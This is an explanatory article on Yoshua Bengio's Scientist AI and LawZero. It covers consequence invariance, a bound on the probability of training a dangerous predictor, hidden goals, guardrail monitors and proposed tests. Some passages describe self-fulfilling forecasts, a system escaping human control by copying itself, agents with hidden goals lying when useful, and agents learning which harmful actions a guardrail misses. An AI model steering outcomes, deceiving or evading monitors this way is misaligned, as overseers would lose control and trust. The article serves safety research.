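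Consequence invariance prohibits this kind of reward. Bengio and colleagues apply it to the training objective, to each adjustment of the weights, and to the choice between saved versions of the Predictor. For example, a developer would break the rule by releasing two versions for a month and keeping the one whose forecasts came true more often, because that version might have helped its forecasts come true. The rule still allows the Predictor to learn to answer questions about consequences, such as whether a published forecast would start a bank run. Developers may also train a later version on records of what happened after the Predictor's release.

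The paper also expresses the rule as a mathematical symmetry. In a simplified version of its example, a marker moves one step left or right along a number line each turn. The chance of a step to the right is whatever the predictor announces, within limits of 25% and 75%, so every announcement in that range is accurate. A predictor could keep the marker near 5 by announcing 75% whenever the marker was below 5 and 25% whenever it was above, and no test of accuracy would reveal the steering.

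Consequence invariance requires the predictor to treat mirror-image situations alike. If the announced chance of a step to the right is 75% at −3, it must be 25% at +3. The steering predictor breaks this rule because its announced chance is 75% at both positions. But the rule allows a predictor that always pushes the marker back towards 0, with an announced chance of 75% at −3 and 25% at +3. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They also say the strength of the protection depends on how many such symmetries exist in the real world, which they have not analyzed.

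### The safety bound

Training could produce a dangerous Predictor by accident, even if it never rewards the Predictor for steering events. Bengio and colleagues therefore derive an upper limit on the probability that this happens. The designers choose a harmful event, such as the system copying itself to an outside server to escape human control. A Predictor counts as dangerous if using it, with the harm check in place, would raise the log-odds of that event by more than a set amount compared with a system that never answers.

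The proof sorts possible Predictors into narrow bands by loss, which measures how far their answers are from the Bayesian posterior. At every step of training,

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the weights are random. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within a band. The table gives an invented example with three bands and C = 50.

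| Loss | Dangerous before training, per million | Most after enrichment, per million | Share of training runs in the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1 | 50 | 10% |
| Middle | 4 | 200 | 30% |
| Low | 2 | 100 | 60% |

Here R is 4 in a million, so the bound is 50 × 4 = 200 in a million, or 1 in 5,000. This bound uses the worst band, so it holds however the training runs are distributed. Weighting the bands by their share of runs lowers the bound to 125 in a million.

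The proof needs little more than the fact that an average cannot exceed its largest term. Whether the result is reassuring depends on C and R, and nobody has measured either. Bengio and colleagues give reasons to expect both to be small. Their argument about R is that serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In their example, a Predictor checks the messages of a mental-health chatbot, and severe harm to 100 users requires it to miss the danger 100 times for each of them. If 1% of Predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be

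0.01¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁻²⁰'⁰⁰⁰

They call this an illustration and say that the theorem does not assume independence, but the figure is so small because the calculation does assume it. A single blind spot, such as a failure to recognize slow emotional manipulation, could cause all 10,000 errors at once. If 1% of the Predictors in a band had that blind spot, R would be at least 1%, and a C of 50 would make the bound at least 50%. They accept in the appendix that dangerous Predictors may not be rare if harmful errors match ways that networks commonly vary.

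The argument that C is small is plausible but not a proof. It relies on consequence invariance. Training has no direct signal towards dangerous Predictors, so it could favor them only if they happened to share another feature that it favors.

Bengio and colleagues also offer a simpler argument that does not involve C or R. With enough computation, the Predictor should approach the posterior, so it should be safe if the posterior is safe when used with the harm check. But the check assesses one answer at a time, and small risks can accumulate. If 1,000 answers each added 0.01 to the log-odds of harm, and these increases added up, a 0.1% risk would become about 96%. The paper leaves rules for limiting the total to future work.

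### Hidden goals and hidden knowledge

AI safety researchers have long worried that almost any persistent goal gives a system reasons to gain resources and avoid shutdown, and accurate prediction could be such a goal. A network might also develop a goal that its training never rewarded. Bengio and colleagues reply that the Predictor trains on fixed data, keeps no memory between questions, and that giving the false answers a harmful plan requires would increase its loss.

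The last point is weaker if few of the answers are false. If safety questions make up 1% of training, and a Predictor is wrong on 1% of those, the errors affect only one training question in 10,000. The paper partly addresses this by requiring training to give substantial weight to safety questions, but how much weight would be enough is an open question.

A network may also contain information that it never expresses in words. Because the Predictor rates each of the Explainer's statements, a false explanation should often conflict with other answers. Bengio and colleagues concede that this check covers only what the system can put into words. They argue that a hidden process could cause serious harm only through a coordinated pattern of wrong answers, which the safety bound already applies to. This argument also depends on C and R being small.

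Forecasts that influence events raise a different problem, because more than one forecast can be accurate. Suppose a team's chance of defeat stays at 30% if the system publishes 30%, but publishing 80% discourages the players and raises it to 80%. Fornasiere and colleagues would train the system only on conditional questions, such as how likely defeat would be if it published 80%. Each question has one right answer, so the system never gains by choosing the more convenient forecast. The scaffold could then pick whichever forecast makes the least definite prediction. Fornasiere and colleagues say that ensuring accurate answers to such conditional questions remains an open problem.

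### Less fabrication and less danger

The theorem does not cover ordinary fabrication, because Bengio and colleagues exclude harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computation. If the Predictor gave a doctor one wrong dose and the patient died, the theorem would still hold. The theorem also excludes deliberate misuse, agents built on top of the Predictor, and several Predictors interacting. It measures danger by the posterior, so it misses hazards that the training data do not reveal. The case for expecting fewer false statements from the Predictor rests on the separate accuracy argument, which assumes that training brings the Predictor close to the posterior.

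Still, the two aims overlap. Rewarding a model for pleasing people can encourage both bluffing and manipulation, so removing that reward should reduce both. A system that checks other systems for danger also has to predict harm accurately. LawZero goes further and says there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. This may be true of an ideal Predictor, because the posterior is the target for both. But the complete system gives up some usefulness for safety whenever it withholds an accurate answer because someone could misuse it.

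Some ways of reducing fabrication also seem compatible with consequence invariance. If developers score answers against a fixed key and subtract points for errors, the score, unlike a user's approval, does not depend on the answers' effects in the world. Developers could therefore reward abstention this way whether or not they accept the rest of LawZero's argument.

Reducing hallucination and making a system safe are different aims, because an accurate system can still be dangerous. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin suggested that current models already represent the truth internally and then distort it to achieve their goals. Bengio agreed that they represent it, and said that reasoning about the truth improves both predictions and actions. An agent with a hidden goal would therefore also benefit from accurate beliefs, and it might rarely say anything false until a lie was useful. A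 small model that constantly makes up book titles, on the other hand, is unlikely to escape human control. A database could stop it from inventing titles without changing its goals. Removing goals would not fill gaps in the data either, so a Predictor with no goals would still lack missing facts such as a person's birthday.

Scientist AI's advantage on false claims may also be narrower than it appears. Wiblin noted that current models mostly reject conspiracy theories such as a flat Earth, even though many people repeat them. Bengio largely accepted this and pointed instead to biases that most people share. But errors that nearly everyone makes may be the hardest for Scientist AI to detect, because the data contain the least disagreement about them.

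### The case for improving current systems

Current models already do work that people pay for, and their progress is measurable. The share of AA-Omniscience questions that a leading model answered wrongly fell by about half in a year, while LawZero has no comparable result.

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin set out the reasoning of safety researchers who work on these models. They may think that companies are running a 50% risk of disaster, and that "just patching the very dumbest stuff that we're doing" could cut it to 10%. A perfect new design could then reduce the risk by at most another 10 percentage points, compared with 40 from the patches. The figures were Wiblin's illustration, not any company's estimate. Work on current models also protects people who use them now.

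Bengio answered that a 10% risk, or even 1%, is unacceptable, and that trying another approach would cost a fraction of what companies spend. He called current safety work a game of cat and mouse that the companies may be losing, but said nobody, including himself, can guarantee it will fail. The disagreement is partly about whether patches will keep working as models become more capable. Wiblin's impression was that company staff are pleased with how well their everyday methods work but scared of what is coming, because models are getting better at recognizing tests.

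In *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix for AI’s biggest risks* (Goldman, 2026), Bengio said that OpenAI and Anthropic believe they must keep building frontier models themselves to do anything positive with AI. Wiblin paraphrased Anthropic's view as being that others would do the same work more dangerously if it didn't. Bengio thinks that competition makes this reasoning rational for each company but harmful overall. He also suspects that people in AI are biased towards believing that their work is beneficial, as he once was. The same bias could affect his confidence in Scientist AI, as he acknowledged when he said that he also wants to feel good about his work.

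### Cost and timing

Scientist AI could use the same networks and most of the same training methods as current models, so Bengio expects a version of equal size to cost about as much to train. Using that version to monitor another model would roughly double the computing cost, because a company would need both. A smaller monitor would be cheaper, and Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a smaller one might be enough, since predicting harm is a narrower task. He accepted that a more capable model could still outwit it.

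LawZero cannot afford to build a full-scale version. Training a model as large as the leading ones from scratch would cost billions of dollars. In April, Bengio said that LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropy, not the roughly $100 million that Wiblin had seen mentioned online. Bengio expected it to have hundreds of millions soon through talks with governments. Patriquin (2026) reports in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* that LawZero had roughly 40 staff in July, and that its co-president, Sam Ramadori, thought it could grow to 100 within a year. Ramadori was also seeking money from Canada's federal government for growth and computing. LawZero's backers include the Gates Foundation and, according to Goldman, Coefficient Giving and the Future of Life Institute, which fund work on catastrophic risks.

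The schedule is a bigger problem than the budget. In January, Bengio told Goldman that the work could be done in "a reasonable number of years". In April, he said that an agent with the strongest guarantees might take "more years than months". According to 80,000 Hours, Paul Christiano, a co-inventor of training from human feedback, expects AI capabilities to improve much faster in 2027 and 2028 as AI automates AI research. If he is right, the full version of Scientist AI could arrive after other systems have become far more powerful.

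Bengio proposes building something useful early and improving it for as long as time allows. LawZero's first product would be a guardrail, a monitor that blocks harmful actions by existing agents. The fastest way LawZero could make one is by fine-tuning an open-weight model, but Bengio said that this would lose the mathematical guarantee.

The early guardrail would also face the hardest conditions, because an agent that another company trained by reinforcement learning could learn which harmful actions the guardrail fails to block. Bengio called a fully adversarial contest of this kind hopeless. His solution is to train the agent and guardrail together in one network and avoid pushing the agent into areas where the guardrail is uncertain. LawZero could not do this with another company's finished agent. But a separate guardrail could still catch some failures, and Wiblin argued that even a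 less capable one would be more independent than a model that monitors itself.

### Whether a predictor can compete with agents

Companies want systems that act, and Wiblin asked whether a predictor could learn practical skills such as using a web page. Bengio replied that it could learn from records of what agents did and what happened next. Software could then use the predictor to estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve the user's goal without causing harm, and choose accordingly. The July paper does not prove that such an agent would be safe. LawZero describes this as current research.

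A commenter on Wiblin's summary of the interview doubted that this would be enough. The commenter described a war in which one army has a system that advises soldiers where to aim, while the other has a system that simply shoots. Similarly, a business that asks an AI for advice could lose to one staffed entirely by AI. Another commenter expected Scientist AI to be uncompetitive and so to exist alongside more dangerous systems. Even a perfectly safe Predictor would not make those systems safe. Bengio agrees that a technical solution is not enough and also wants international agreements.

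Bengio expects Scientist AI to be more capable than a conventional model of the same size, because it would reason in explicit steps and learn causes that stay the same when circumstances change. Wiblin asked why companies were not already investing in it if that were true. Bengio said that they did not really understand the idea, partly because he had not yet published the mathematics, and that competition kept them focused on small changes to current methods. LawZero has since published the mathematics, so its absence no longer explains their reluctance, but experimental results would be more persuasive.

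### The tests LawZero proposes

Bengio described two kinds of experiment to 80,000 Hours. In the first, LawZero would train small models, with fewer than about 10 billion weights, from scratch on contextualized data with the new objective. It would then compare their honesty and ability with those of an open-weight model of the same size trained on the same data. This would be the cleaner test of the method, but it would not show whether the results hold for much larger models.

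The second experiment would fine-tune an existing model, preferably a base model, with the new objective and data. LawZero would measure deception during fine-tuning and hope to see it fall without a loss of ability. However, most open-weight models LawZero has tried score worse on standard benchmarks after a little fine-tuning on anything. Bengio suspects their developers fitted them too closely to those benchmarks. Fine-tuning a second copy for just as long on ordinary data would help separate this effect from that of the new method.

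Bengio and colleagues also propose a way to test the safety bound. Researchers would train many Predictors from different random starting points, sort them by loss, and search each band for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim that dangerous Predictors are rare, but supporting the claim would take a very large sample. If researchers drew 1,000 Predictors at random from a band and found none dangerous, they could be 95% confident only that the dangerous share was below about 0.3%. With a C of 50, the safety bound would still be 15%. To support the share of 4 in a million in the invented example, they would need to draw about 750,000 Predictors and find none dangerous. Low-loss bands would be even harder to sample, because random weights almost never produce an accurate network.

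Another test would examine C. Researchers would take Predictors with similar loss and check whether anything that affects training, such as the size of their weight updates, predicts which ones are dangerous. If so, training could favor dangerous Predictors by accident. Researchers would have to measure a milder kind of failure in place of the real danger, so the result would depend on how closely the two were related.

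The two experiments that Bengio described focus on deception and ability, so LawZero would need to add factual questions to test whether the method also reduces fabrication. A useful set would include facts missing from the training data and false claims that appear in it many times. The comparison model should also be trained with rewards for abstaining. Otherwise, Scientist AI might score better only because it had learned to decline to answer, which a conventional model can also learn.
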